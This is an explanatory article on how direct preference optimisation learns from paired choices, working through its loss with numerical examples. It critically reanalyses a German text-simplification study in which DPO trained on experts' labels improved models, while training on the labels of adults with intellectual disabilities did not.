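# How well direct preference optimisation captures the preferences of diverse user groups

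## What DPO learns from people's choices, and how to tell whether it has learned a group's preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices. A person reads two outputs for the same input and picks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards outputs like the one they picked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use people's choices to fit a separate reward model, which scores outputs as those people might, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. DPO uses the same kind of choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

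The people who label DPO's training data may disagree with one another, and may not want what the eventual users want. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, encountered this problem in German text simplification, the automatic rewriting of difficult sentences in easier language. They trained models separately on the choices of adults with intellectual disabilities, who were the intended readers, and of four simplification experts. DPO moved some models towards the experts' collective preferences, but none measurably towards those of the intended readers. Explaining this result requires establishing what DPO learns from a choice and what it means for a model to capture a group's preferences.

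### From a choice to a loss

Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it further on worked examples of the task, such as difficult sentences paired with professional simplifications. Next, they make two copies of the resulting model. One stays frozen as the reference model, while DPO changes the other.

DPO also needs preference pairs. Each consists of an input $x$, the output $y_w$ that a person chose and the output $y_l$ that the same person rejected ($w$ and $l$ stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the standard recipe, the fine-tuned model generates both outputs.

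To turn a choice into something a computer can optimise, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

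Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output with a reward one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward three points higher wins 95% of the time. This is a strong assumption because two preference probabilities can determine a third. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, so the model requires them to prefer A to C with probability 0.778.

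RLHF estimates the reward and then looks for the language model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

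In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each output, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. If a reward determines a best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it would be best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

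The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the input, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, it is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\!\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Putting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, which training makes as small as it can:

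$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding probability under the frozen reference model. Logarithms are natural. The loss is an average over the $N$ preference pairs in the dataset, indexed by $i$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one.

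Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues used, and that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen output in a pair and −3 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen output about 7.4 times the reference model's probability and the rejected output about a twentieth of it. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the modelled probability of the person's choice is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss on this pair is −log 0.62, about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the modelled probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69.

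In the example, where $\beta$ is 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires a gap of five between the log-ratios. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a gap of one would be enough, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model fit people's choices while staying closer to its starting point. DPO makes larger corrections for pairs that the model ranks against the label. Each pair's correction to the weights is proportional to σ of the negative margin, which is 0.50 at the start, 0.38 for the pair above, and 0.62 if the model ranked the same two outputs in the wrong order by the same amount.

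DPO uses only the difference in reward between two texts, so a label records which text somebody preferred but not whether either was good enough. Two unreadable simplifications get the same kind of label as two excellent ones.

### One reward for everybody

The DPO loss runs over triples of input, chosen output and rejected output, with no term for the person who chose. If ten people label the same pair and seven pick text A, the dataset contains the same ten entries as if one undecided person had labelled the pair ten times and picked A seven times. The loss is therefore identical in both cases for every setting of the model's weights.

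In pooled training, developers train one model on the labels of all members of a group without recording who gave which label. This treats the group as if it had a single reward function. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this the "preference homogeneity assumption" and point out that standard RLHF makes it as well. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that it often tilts the model towards the majority. The assumption comes more from pooling the labels than from the DPO loss, since anyone with enough labels from one person could fit the same loss to that person alone.

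### Three meanings of capturing a group's preferences

In the narrowest sense, a model has learned a group's preferences if it can predict them. To test this, developers hold back some of the group's labelled pairs from training and measure the share in which the trained model gives the chosen output the higher implicit reward. Gao and colleagues call this share the win rate. Random guessing would score 0.50. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the term accuracy, which it defines in nearly the same way for any reward function, with half a point for a tie. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports 55.38% for the implicit reward of one DPO-trained model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, and 69.97% for a purpose-built reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. One model on one benchmark is weak evidence about DPO in general,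 but it suggests that figures not far above one half are not unusual.

In a more demanding sense, a model has learned a group's preferences if it writes what the group likes. To test this, researchers give the DPO model and its reference model the same input, show people the two outputs side by side, and count how often they prefer the DPO model's. Gao and colleagues call this the DPO supremacy score; head-to-head share is a plainer name. The term "win rate" can cause confusion here, because Rafailov and colleagues use it for comparisons of generated outputs. They report a win rate of about 61% for DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, meaning that GPT-4, standing in for human judges, preferred the model's summary to a human-written one in about 61% of cases. The result also depends on what the model is compared with. A head-to-head share above one half against the reference model shows that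 DPO improved on its starting point, but the model may still write badly.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that only head-to-head comparisons of this kind should count as evaluation. They require a measure to meet two conditions. First, if the model and its opponent each always write one fixed output, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's. Second, each comparison must be weighted by how often its inputs and outputs occur in actual use. They prove that only the head-to-head measure meets both conditions, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. Prediction on held-out pairs fails the second condition because the model might hardly ever produce the texts in those pairs. The proof concerns what the preference data alone can justify, so prediction may still be useful as a diagnostic.

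Both measures are averages, so they can conceal poor results for some members. Suppose that in a group of ten, eight members prefer the DPO model's output 70% of the time and two prefer it 20% of the time. The group's head-to-head share is 0.60, which counts as a success even though training made the output worse for those two members. A third meaning of capturing a group's preferences is therefore that the model serves each member, or at least each subgroup.

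Researchers disagree about how to score DPO on the preferences of diverse groups. Liu and colleagues describe variants of DPO that minimise the loss of the worst-off group, or the largest regret of any subgroup. Shirali and colleagues object that a worst-case target is not well defined, because reward functions that fit the same choices equally well can produce different rankings of outputs under it. They favour the average reward across types of user. Applying any of these rules requires knowing who gave each label, or at least which subgroup they came from.

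DPO learns which texts people prefer to receive, and these need not resemble the texts they would write. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs of those answers. The model got better at matching held-out preferences, but its outputs moved further from what people write. This is not a defect in a simplification system, because its readers want text they can understand rather than text in their own style.

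### Why a model can predict choices and still write the wrong thing

The worked pair shows that a model can predict a person's choice correctly and still be more likely to generate the output that person rejected. Its log-ratios of +2 and −3 measure how much training changed each output's probability, but not what that probability was to begin with. The gap of five multiplies the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model was a thousand times more likely to write the rejected text, the trained model is still nearly seven times more likely to write it, even though the pair counts towards the win rate.

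Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that this situation is common. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a preference-tuned model gives the chosen output the higher probability. Most of the models they tested scored below 60% on widely used datasets, and DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Length explains some of this, since longer texts have lower probabilities and people often choose the longer one. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on raw probabilities and 54% after a correction for length. Both figures are far below the 98% median they calculated for a model that had optimised the objective perfectly.

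Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen output and −6 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, but here both outputs have become less probable than they were before training. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which may never have appeared in any comparison. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the chosen output's probability "likelihood displacement", and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports steep drops for both chosen and rejected outputs, in training and on test data.

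Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to texts that are just as good. But in experiments with answers of a single token (a word or part of one), *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the two answers were close in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred answer. Two simplifications of one sentence are also meant to be close in meaning, so the same might happen with them, though results for single tokens may not hold for whole sentences.

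DPO also gives a model no signal to move towards high-quality responses that are missing from the comparisons, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves. For example, if both texts in every pair are too hard for a reader, the model can learn perfectly which one the reader disliked less and still never produce one the reader would like.

How much the two measures diverge seems to depend on how far training has gone. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and success in head-to-head comparisons rose together while the model was still near its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it was far away. They used ranking accuracy rather than the win rate as Gao's team defines it, so the finding applies here only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about picking the version of a model that scores best on held-out pairs, which takes no human time, and then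 assuming that people will like what it writes.

### Measuring whether people agree, with themselves and with each other

Neither measure tests how reliable the labels are. To test this, researchers show some pairs twice to the same person and some to several people. The raw percentage of matching answers overstates reliability, because random choices also match some of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the largest amount above chance that was possible. Suppose a reader sees 40 pairs of texts twice and picks the same text both times in 26 of them, or 65%. If the reader picks each option about half the time, chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect repetition and 0 means no more than chance. Someone whose true kappa is near zero can occasionally get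 a small negative value. Gao and colleagues use kappa to measure self-agreement, the consistency of one person's answers with their own earlier ones.

They measure agreement between people with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of people, even when some of them did not label every pair. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement rate to the rate that randomly shuffling all the answers would produce. If people differ in 35% of their shared comparisons and shuffling would make them differ in 50%, alpha is also 0.30.

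Neither number shows why people disagree. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when both systems were strong, and 87% of the time when one was clearly weak. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, but low agreement can evidently mean that the texts were about equally good.

### Whose preferences, and what might go wrong

"Diverse users" can include lay users, target readers and expert annotators. Lay users label outputs without professional training in the task. Target readers are the people a system is built for, who in the German study were adults with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities. They are also lay users, but many lay users have no such disability. Expert annotators have professional training in the task, so they may know a lot about what helps target readers without experiencing a text as those readers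 do.

A demographic group, by contrast, is defined by a shared attribute, such as age or political leaning. Shirali and colleagues, for example, use 5,101 people's answers to a survey question on electric cars to estimate separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Their theory, however, is about "user types", whose members have similar reward functions. Attributes are easy to record, unlike reward functions, but grouping people by an attribute does not necessarily group them by reward function. Evidence that voters of two parties want different things from a model is of little help in judging whether two readers with intellectual disabilities want different things.

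When DPO fails to capture what such a group prefers, there are four candidate explanations, and more than one may hold at once:

- The members of the group disagree with one another, so that no single model suits them all.
- Their answers are unstable, so that the same person would choose differently on another occasion.
- The annotation task distorts their answers, so that the labels record something other than what they prefer.
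- The learning method is unsuitable, so that DPO misses preferences that the labels do contain.

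## The study in which DPO worked for experts but not for target readers

The German study is unusual because its target readers helped to train the models. Säuberli and colleagues (2024) note in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* that experts or crowdworkers usually evaluate simplification systems, rather than the people who need simplified texts. According to Gao and colleagues, when people with intellectual disabilities do take part, they typically judge finished outputs, and developers seldom use those judgements to improve the system.

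Gao and colleagues posted their study in July 2025. *German4All* (2025), a dataset and model for paraphrasing German texts at a chosen level of difficulty, cited it as a preprint that August. No journal or conference version, replication or reanalysis seems to have followed, so the result comes from a single experiment. At least one later paper overstates that result. In *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*, Moreno and Martínez (2026) write that the final evaluation indicated that DPO was effective for personalising simplification, though they add that researchers need better ways of eliciting preferences. The experts' results partly support that description, but the target readers' do not.

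### Both groups labelled the same pairs

The study's dataset is called HF4ATS, short for Human Feedback for Automatic Text Simplification. The part used for supervised fine-tuning contains 5,200 German news sentences from the Austrian Press Agency, each paired with a professional simplification. The study used 3,600 of these pairs for training. The "complex" sentences were already fairly plain, since they came from articles at level B1 (intermediate) on the European scale for language learners. The simplifications came from articles at level A2 (elementary).

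Gao and colleagues fine-tuned several models of seven or eight billion parameters and kept three. DiscoLeo-Llama and LeoLM-Mistral had extra training on German text, while Llama-3.1 is a general multilingual model. They then used each model to generate 20 simplifications for each of another 8,000 news sentences.

Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics turned these outputs into preference pairs. For a given sentence, they picked two simplifications by the same model, without knowing which model it was. They looked for texts that were supported by the original sentence, that people with intellectual disabilities could follow, and that simplified in different ways (one might split the sentence while the other left something out). They also tried to match the information in the two texts, and judged that they had done so in 78% of pairs. The DPO dataset contains 3,009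 of the resulting pairs.

This screening kept out a lot of nonsense, but it often left readers choosing between two acceptable texts. Target readers sometimes found the choice hard because the texts were so similar or both suited them.

The fifteen target readers had an average age of 27.4. They worked on tablets in supervised sessions run by an Austrian partner organisation. They saw two simplifications side by side, without the original sentence, and chose one by pressing the button below it, which was labelled "I understand this text better" in German. The four experts, all native German speakers, labelled the same pairs, and two of them also saw the original sentence.

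The target readers are numbered ta01 to ta15 and the experts ea01 to ea04. Before training, the team removed all labels from ta06, ta08 and ta09, which left twelve target readers. Reader ta06 had overwhelmingly chosen the same side, which suggests that this person did not understand or follow the instructions.

Each pair then had one label from each group. The two groups' training sets contained the same sentences and simplifications, and differed only in which text in each pair was labelled "chosen". This is the design's best feature, because neither the texts nor the amount of data can explain a difference between models trained on the two sets.

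For each group, the team used about 2,407 labels for training, 301 for choosing among saved versions of the model (checkpoints), and 301 for the final test. They ran DPO separately for each combination of model and group, which produced six main models. In every run, they saved a checkpoint after each 120 training pairs and kept the one with the highest win rate on the labels reserved for choosing checkpoints.

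### How consistently the two groups answered

The team planned to show each person 40 to 45 pairs twice, and another 40 to 45 pairs that other members of the group also saw. The two texts in each pair appeared in random order each time.

The ten target readers with usable repeats were all less consistent than any of the experts. Their self-agreement ranged from −0.045 to 0.300, with a mean of about 0.07. The experts scored 0.376, 0.420, 0.745 and 0.755, with a mean of 0.57.

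These numbers are imprecise for any one person. With about 42 repeats, someone whose true kappa is zero could easily score anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. The gap between the groups is too large to be explained by this imprecision, but the ranking of individual target readers may be mostly chance. The team later used this ranking to decide who would judge the finished models.

Experts also agreed with one another more than target readers did. Among target readers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.019 for pairs by DiscoLeo-Llama, 0.003 for Llama-3.1 and −0.016 for LeoLM-Mistral. Among experts, it was 0.324, 0.248 and 0.536 for the same models. If both options are equally popular overall, these values mean that two experts chose the same text between about 62% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, while two target readers did so about half the time, as expected by chance.

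Target readers chose the left-hand text in 36.65% of their labels, compared with 47.44% for experts. Since the sides were random, both figures should be within about two percentage points of 50% for a sample of this size. The experts' figure is slightly low, but the target readers' is far too low to be chance, even after the team removed ta06. Some of the target readers' labels must therefore reflect a text's position on the screen, and labels this unreliable may leave little for any training method to learn.

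### What training changed

The table gives the automatic results from Gao and colleagues for the three reference models and the six DPO models. The win rates use each group's own held-out labels. The other scores come from 800 separate news sentences.

| Model | Version | Win rate | Reading difficulty (lower is easier) | BERTScore | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | Reference | – | 6.52 | 0.905 | 46.22 |
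| | DPO, target readers | 0.52 | 6.19 | 0.785 | 44.41 |
| | DPO, experts | 0.61 | 4.03 | 0.781 | 42.50 |
| Llama-3.1 | Reference | – | 5.85 | 0.887 | 45.94 |
| | DPO, target readers | 0.51 | 5.80 | 0.876 | 46.11 |
| | DPO, experts | 0.61 | 4.68 | 0.844 | 46.45 |
| LeoLM-Mistral | Reference | – | 6.21 | 0.905 | 44.55 |
| | DPO, target readers | 0.44 | 5.68 | 0.778 | 43.73 |
| | DPO, experts | 0.61 | 4.80 | 0.834 | 44.92 |

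With about 301 test pairs, a win rate has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. The experts' 0.61 is clearly better than guessing, but the target readers' 0.52 and 0.51 are within the margin of error of 0.5. LeoLM-Mistral's 0.44 is slightly lower than chance would usually produce, though one such result among three models is not very surprising. In all three models, the gap between the groups is wide enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But the three comparisons aren't independent, because they use the same test pairs and the same people's labels.

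The *Wiener Sachtextformel* scores the reading difficulty of German non-fiction, from 4 for a very simple text to 15 for a very complex one. It adds 0.2744 times the percentage of long words to 0.2656 times the average number of words per sentence, then subtracts 1.693. Training on experts' labels lowered the score by 1.2 to 2.5 points. The largest drop, for DiscoLeo-Llama, equals cutting about nine words from every sentence or lowering the share of long words by nine percentage points. Training on target readers' labels lowered the score by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, and the change for Llama-3.1 is too small to distinguish from zero.

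Two other scores compare the output with a professional simplification of the same sentence. SARI is higher when a model keeps, adds and deletes the same words as the professional did, and it changed little except for DiscoLeo-Llama. BERTScore uses a language model to measure similarity of meaning, and it fell for all six DPO models. Gao and colleagues interpret this fall as a loss of meaning. They may be right, but each sentence had only one professional version for comparison, so a faithful simplification in different words would also score lower.

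Training with DPO on target readers' labels changed two of the three models but made their texts only slightly easier. The BERTScores of DiscoLeo-Llama and LeoLM-Mistral fell by about 0.12, at least as much as in the corresponding expert-trained models, meaning that their texts became less similar to professional simplifications. Their sentences and words did not get much shorter. Llama-3.1 barely changed on any measure.

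### Training on selected labels

Gao and colleagues repeated the training on four subsets of the labels. One kept only pairs whose texts carried equal information, and another only pairs written by the model being trained. A third kept only the labels of the four target readers or two experts with the highest self-agreement, and the last only those of the four target readers or two experts who agreed most with one another. The table gives the win rates for DiscoLeo-Llama, Llama-3.1 and LeoLM-Mistral, in that order.

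| Labels used for training and testing | Target readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52, 0.51, 0.44 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |
| Pairs with equal information | 0.47, 0.48, 0.46 | 0.63, 0.58, 0.61 |
| Pairs by the model in training | 0.49, 0.54, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.65, 0.59 |
| Highest self-agreement | 0.51, 0.61, 0.58 | 0.61, 0.64, 0.68 |
| Highest between-person agreement | 0.54, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.64, 0.63, 0.56 |

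Restricting the training pairs had no consistent effect, which counts somewhat against two technical explanations for DPO's failure with target readers. The first is that pairs with unequal information might have confused readers who could not see the original, but removing those pairs did not help target-trained models overall. The second is that roughly two thirds of each model's training pairs in the main runs came from the other two models, whereas in standard DPO a model learns from its own outputs. Training each model only on its own outputs raised the target readers' win rate for two models and lowered it for the third, always by less than the margin of error.

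Restricting whose labels are used looks more promising. In the two bottom rows, nine of the twelve win rates are higher than with all labels, one is the same, and two are lower. The largest increase was from 0.44 to 0.58, for LeoLM-Mistral on the most self-consistent target readers. Gao and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences help DPO more than the choice of model or pairs does.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because each subset supplied the test labels as well as the training labels. Suppose a model always picks the text each reader really prefers. If readers press the wrong button 40% of the time, its win rate is 0.60. If they do so only 30% of the time, the same model's win rate is 0.70. The rise from 0.44 to 0.58 could therefore reflect better training, less noisy test labels, or both. To separate these effects, one would have to score the model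 trained on everybody's labels against the same four readers' test labels, and the study doesn't report that score.

The subset test sets were also small. Before rounding, the three win rates for the most self-consistent target readers are 65/128, 78/128 and 74/128, which suggests a test set of 128 pairs and a margin of error of almost nine percentage points. Only Llama-3.1's win rate of 0.61 is clearly above one half, and DiscoLeo-Llama did slightly worse than it did with all labels.

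The team also tested whether experts could stand in for target readers. They trained a model on all the experts' labels and measured its win rate on labels from the four most self-consistent target readers. The win rate stayed near 50% throughout training, so a model that had learned something about the experts' choices could not predict these readers' choices. The readers may want different things from the experts, or they may want the same things but answer too erratically for it to show. The test result would be much the same in either case.

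### Which outputs people preferred

The head-to-head comparisons are more relevant to a simplification service. Each DPO model and its reference model generated five simplifications of each sentence taken from the DPO test set. One of the people who had built the original pairs then matched DPO outputs with reference outputs under the same quality criteria, without knowing which model had produced which output. Only the 50 sentences that yielded an acceptable pair for all six DPO models were kept, giving 300 pairs.

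Each group judged the 150 pairs from the three models trained on its own labels. All four experts took part, but the team invited only the four target readers with the highest self-agreement: ta05 (0.300), ta04 (0.168), ta12 (0.155) and ta10 (0.065). Target reader ta11 narrowly missed selection with 0.063.

Three of the four target readers clearly preferred the reference models. Only ta10, who had been chosen over ta11 for the last place in the group by a margin of 0.002, preferred the DPO models. Among the DPO models, ta04 and ta05 judged LeoLM-Mistral most favourably, while ta12 judged Llama-3.1 most favourably. In total, target readers chose the DPO output in 262 of 600 comparisons, a head-to-head share of 0.44.

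Three of the four experts preferred the DPO version of every model. All four gave DiscoLeo-Llama the best result against the reference model, usually by a wide margin. Its texts had also become the easiest according to the readability formula, so these experts may have been rewarding short sentences and short words. This link is a guess, because the automatic scores come from other sentences and a different way of generating text.

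DPO was only partly successful for the experts. Averaged over the four of them, one of the three models had a head-to-head share of 0.50, no better than its reference model. The one dissenter, ea02, preferred the reference models despite having the highest self-agreement in the study, so consistent labels did not guarantee a model that the expert liked. This expert saw the original sentences and might have noticed lost content that the others missed, but ea04 also saw the originals and sided with the majority.

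### How much 50 pairs can show

To decide whether a group as a whole preferred a DPO model, Gao and colleagues took the majority vote on each of the 50 pairs and broke ties at random. They then ran a one-sided binomial test, which calculates how likely DPO would be to win at least as many pairs if each were decided by a fair coin flip. By this test, the experts collectively preferred the DPO versions of the two German-tuned models. No model trained on target readers' labels passed the test.

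Passing takes 32 wins out of 50. A fair coin gives 32 or more about 3% of the time and 31 or more about 6% of the time, and the team had set the limit at 5%. That is a demanding standard for so few pairs:

| True share of pairs on which the group favours DPO | Chance of reaching 32 wins out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 34% |
| 0.65 | 62% |
| 0.70 | 86% |

A DPO model that the group really favoured on 60% of pairs would fail the significance test about two times in three. The team would have needed about 160 pairs per model to detect such a preference four times out of five. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit.

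Ties make the test even less sensitive. If four readers answer independently and each is equally likely to choose either text, they split two against two on three eighths of the pairs, or about 19 out of 50, and a random draw then decides those pairs. Something like this could well have happened among the target readers, since between-person agreement was near zero in the labelling phase.

The target readers preferred the DPO models in only 262 of their 600 judgements. If all four readers had guessed, a total at least that far from 300 would occur only about twice in a thousand repetitions. A habit of pressing the button on one side does not explain the result either, because the sides were random. At least some of the choices must have depended on the texts, and on balance they favoured the reference models. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that DPO probably helped these readers and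 the study was merely too small to prove it. The team's one-sided tests could not detect a preference for the reference models because they tested only for a preference for DPO.

This lean against DPO probably does not generalise very far, because it comes from only four people and 50 source sentences. If target readers in general had no leaning, three or more out of four would still come down against DPO by chance in five cases out of sixteen. It is fairly safe to say that these four readers, taken together, did not prefer the DPO models and probably liked them less. It is much less certain whether other adults with intellectual disabilities would react in the same way.

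The experts' positive result also warrants some caution. Gao and colleagues ran the experts' tests both with and without ea02, whom they describe as an outlier. Leaving out the one person who disagreed makes the others' preference look stronger. Running three tests at the 5% level also gives roughly a one-in-seven chance of at least one false positive. Still, three experts preferred DPO in all three models, and the win rates on held-out labels also favour DPO, so the experts' preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

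### Differences between the groups besides disability and training

The two training sets contained the same texts, but twelve target readers labelled one, averaging about 250 labels each, while four experts labelled the other, with about 750 each. If individuals differ in taste, the target readers' set covers more tastes, with less information about each. Their preferences could therefore have been harder to learn even if they were as consistent as the experts.

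The final comparison also favoured the experts. The four experts judged models trained entirely on their own labels, while the four target readers judged models whose training labels came partly from eight other people with lower self-agreement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a model trained on a different subset might have done better. They had trained models on the four target readers' labels alone but never showed people the outputs.

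Another difference is that two experts saw the original sentences and no target reader did. This probably doesn't explain why the experts were more consistent, because average self-agreement was almost the same for the two who saw the originals (0.755 and 0.376) and the two who did not (0.745 and 0.420). Seeing the originals could still have affected what the experts preferred, since only someone who has read the original can tell whether a simplification leaves out something important.

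The team saved about 20 checkpoints per run and kept the one with the highest win rate. For the experts, this selected checkpoints that had learned something. For the target readers, whose test win rates ended up around one half, the best checkpoint may have come out ahead largely by chance. The selected checkpoints had seen between 1,080 and 2,280 training pairs, so the groups' models also differ in how long they had trained. Once a model has moved far from its reference, it can predict preferences better without writing better, so the target readers might have preferred an earlier checkpoint, but they were not shown one.

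The training settings could also matter. Apart from using a smaller batch size, the team reused the settings they had selected for supervised fine-tuning, and they report results for only one value of $\beta$. The same settings may not suit both groups equally well. Erratic labels may require smaller training steps or a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference model.

The person who assembled the final pairs picked them by hand, rejecting outputs that were unfaithful or hard to follow. This limits the results for both groups, because the head-to-head shares describe acceptable outputs rather than typical ones. The comparison would largely miss any change DPO made in how often a model produces bad simplifications. Hand-picking also violates Zhang and Ranganath's requirement that each comparison count according to how often its texts occur in actual use.

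Target readers never saw the outputs of the expert-trained models, although by the readability formula these models write much easier German than either the reference models or the models trained on target readers' labels. The transfer test only shows that the expert-trained models could not predict which of two older texts a target reader had picked. A model can fail at that and still write texts that the same reader likes. For an organisation deciding whose labels to pay for, the most useful test may be to have target readers compare the expert-trained models' outputs with those of the other models.

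### The causes that the study suggests

Gao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the two groups' results differ: target readers may vary more in their preferences, they lack training in simplification, or they may have had difficulty following the annotation task. They also suspect that DPO works poorly with labels like these, and propose trying KTO, a method in which people judge one text at a time.

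The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the target readers differed from the experts in all three respects. The near-zero agreement between the twelve target readers could have arisen because they had firm but conflicting tastes or because they were unsure what the buttons were for.

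## The view that one model cannot represent people who disagree

On this view, DPO failed in the German study because of preference diversity, meaning stable differences between people in what they prefer. The twelve target readers would have had firm tastes that conflicted. For example, one might have wanted short sentences while another wanted every difficult word explained, and both would have recorded their preferences accurately. Pooled training would then have combined twelve clear sets of preferences into one inconsistent set, and a better annotation procedure would not have helped.

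Much of the support for this view is mathematical. It concerns what DPO would learn from sincere annotators who disagree if developers had unlimited labels from them, so the problem it describes does not come from small datasets.

### DPO counts votes

Each person's choices may fit the Bradley–Terry model even when the group's combined choices do not. Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce the choices of certain mixed groups. DPO fits a single reward anyway, so the result is a compromise between the types of user.

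Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already worked out what the compromise is for RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues adapt their result to DPO. With unlimited labels, the implicit reward ranks outputs by their Borda count. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point each time a voter places a rival below them. For language models, the normalised Borda count of an output $y$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative $y'$:

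$$\text{NBC}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which developers sampled the outputs that people compared, and $P$ averages over all types of annotator. To see where the rule comes from, consider a model flexible enough to give each output any implicit reward. Setting the slope of the pooled DPO loss to zero gives, for every output,

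$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big)\big] = \text{NBC}(y \mid x)$$

The left side is the average win probability that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the average in the data. Since the left side rises with the implicit reward of $y$, an output that wins more often must have a higher implicit reward. When everybody has the same reward function, this ranking agrees with that function. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of the overlap between machine learning and voting theory, treat the link to Borda count as an accepted finding.

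In a mixed group, counting wins can produce a different ranking from averaging rewards. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two outputs, in which 90% of people give the first a reward of 0.5 and the second a reward of 1, so they mildly prefer the second. The other 10% also give the first 0.5, but they find the second offensive and give it −10.

The average reward of the offensive output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, below the other output's 0.5. But the majority chooses the offensive output with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the minority almost never does, so the pooled probability of choosing it is 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.00 = 0.56. The Borda counts are 0.53 for the offensive output and 0.47 for the other, so DPO ranks the offensive output higher, as the majority does.

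DPO and training to maximise average reward could produce very different behaviour. To match a pooled probability of 0.56, DPO needs a margin of 0.24 in favour of the offensive output. If $\beta$ is 0.1, as in the German study, DPO multiplies the odds of that output over the other by about 11. Training to maximise average reward would instead divide those odds by about 400.

The minority loses because a person can reject an output only once per comparison, however much they dislike it. If the 10% merely disliked the second output and gave it −1, the ranking by average reward would reverse, favouring the second output by 0.8 to 0.5, but the labels would barely change, with a pooled probability of 0.58 instead of 0.56.

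Whether DPO is wrong to choose the offensive output depends on what a shared model should do. A majority vote would also choose it, and Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question. Choices reveal a user type's rewards only up to an added constant, so their objection to worst-case targets applies to every rule for combining rewards except weighted sums. Among weighted sums, the plain average gives everyone equal weight.

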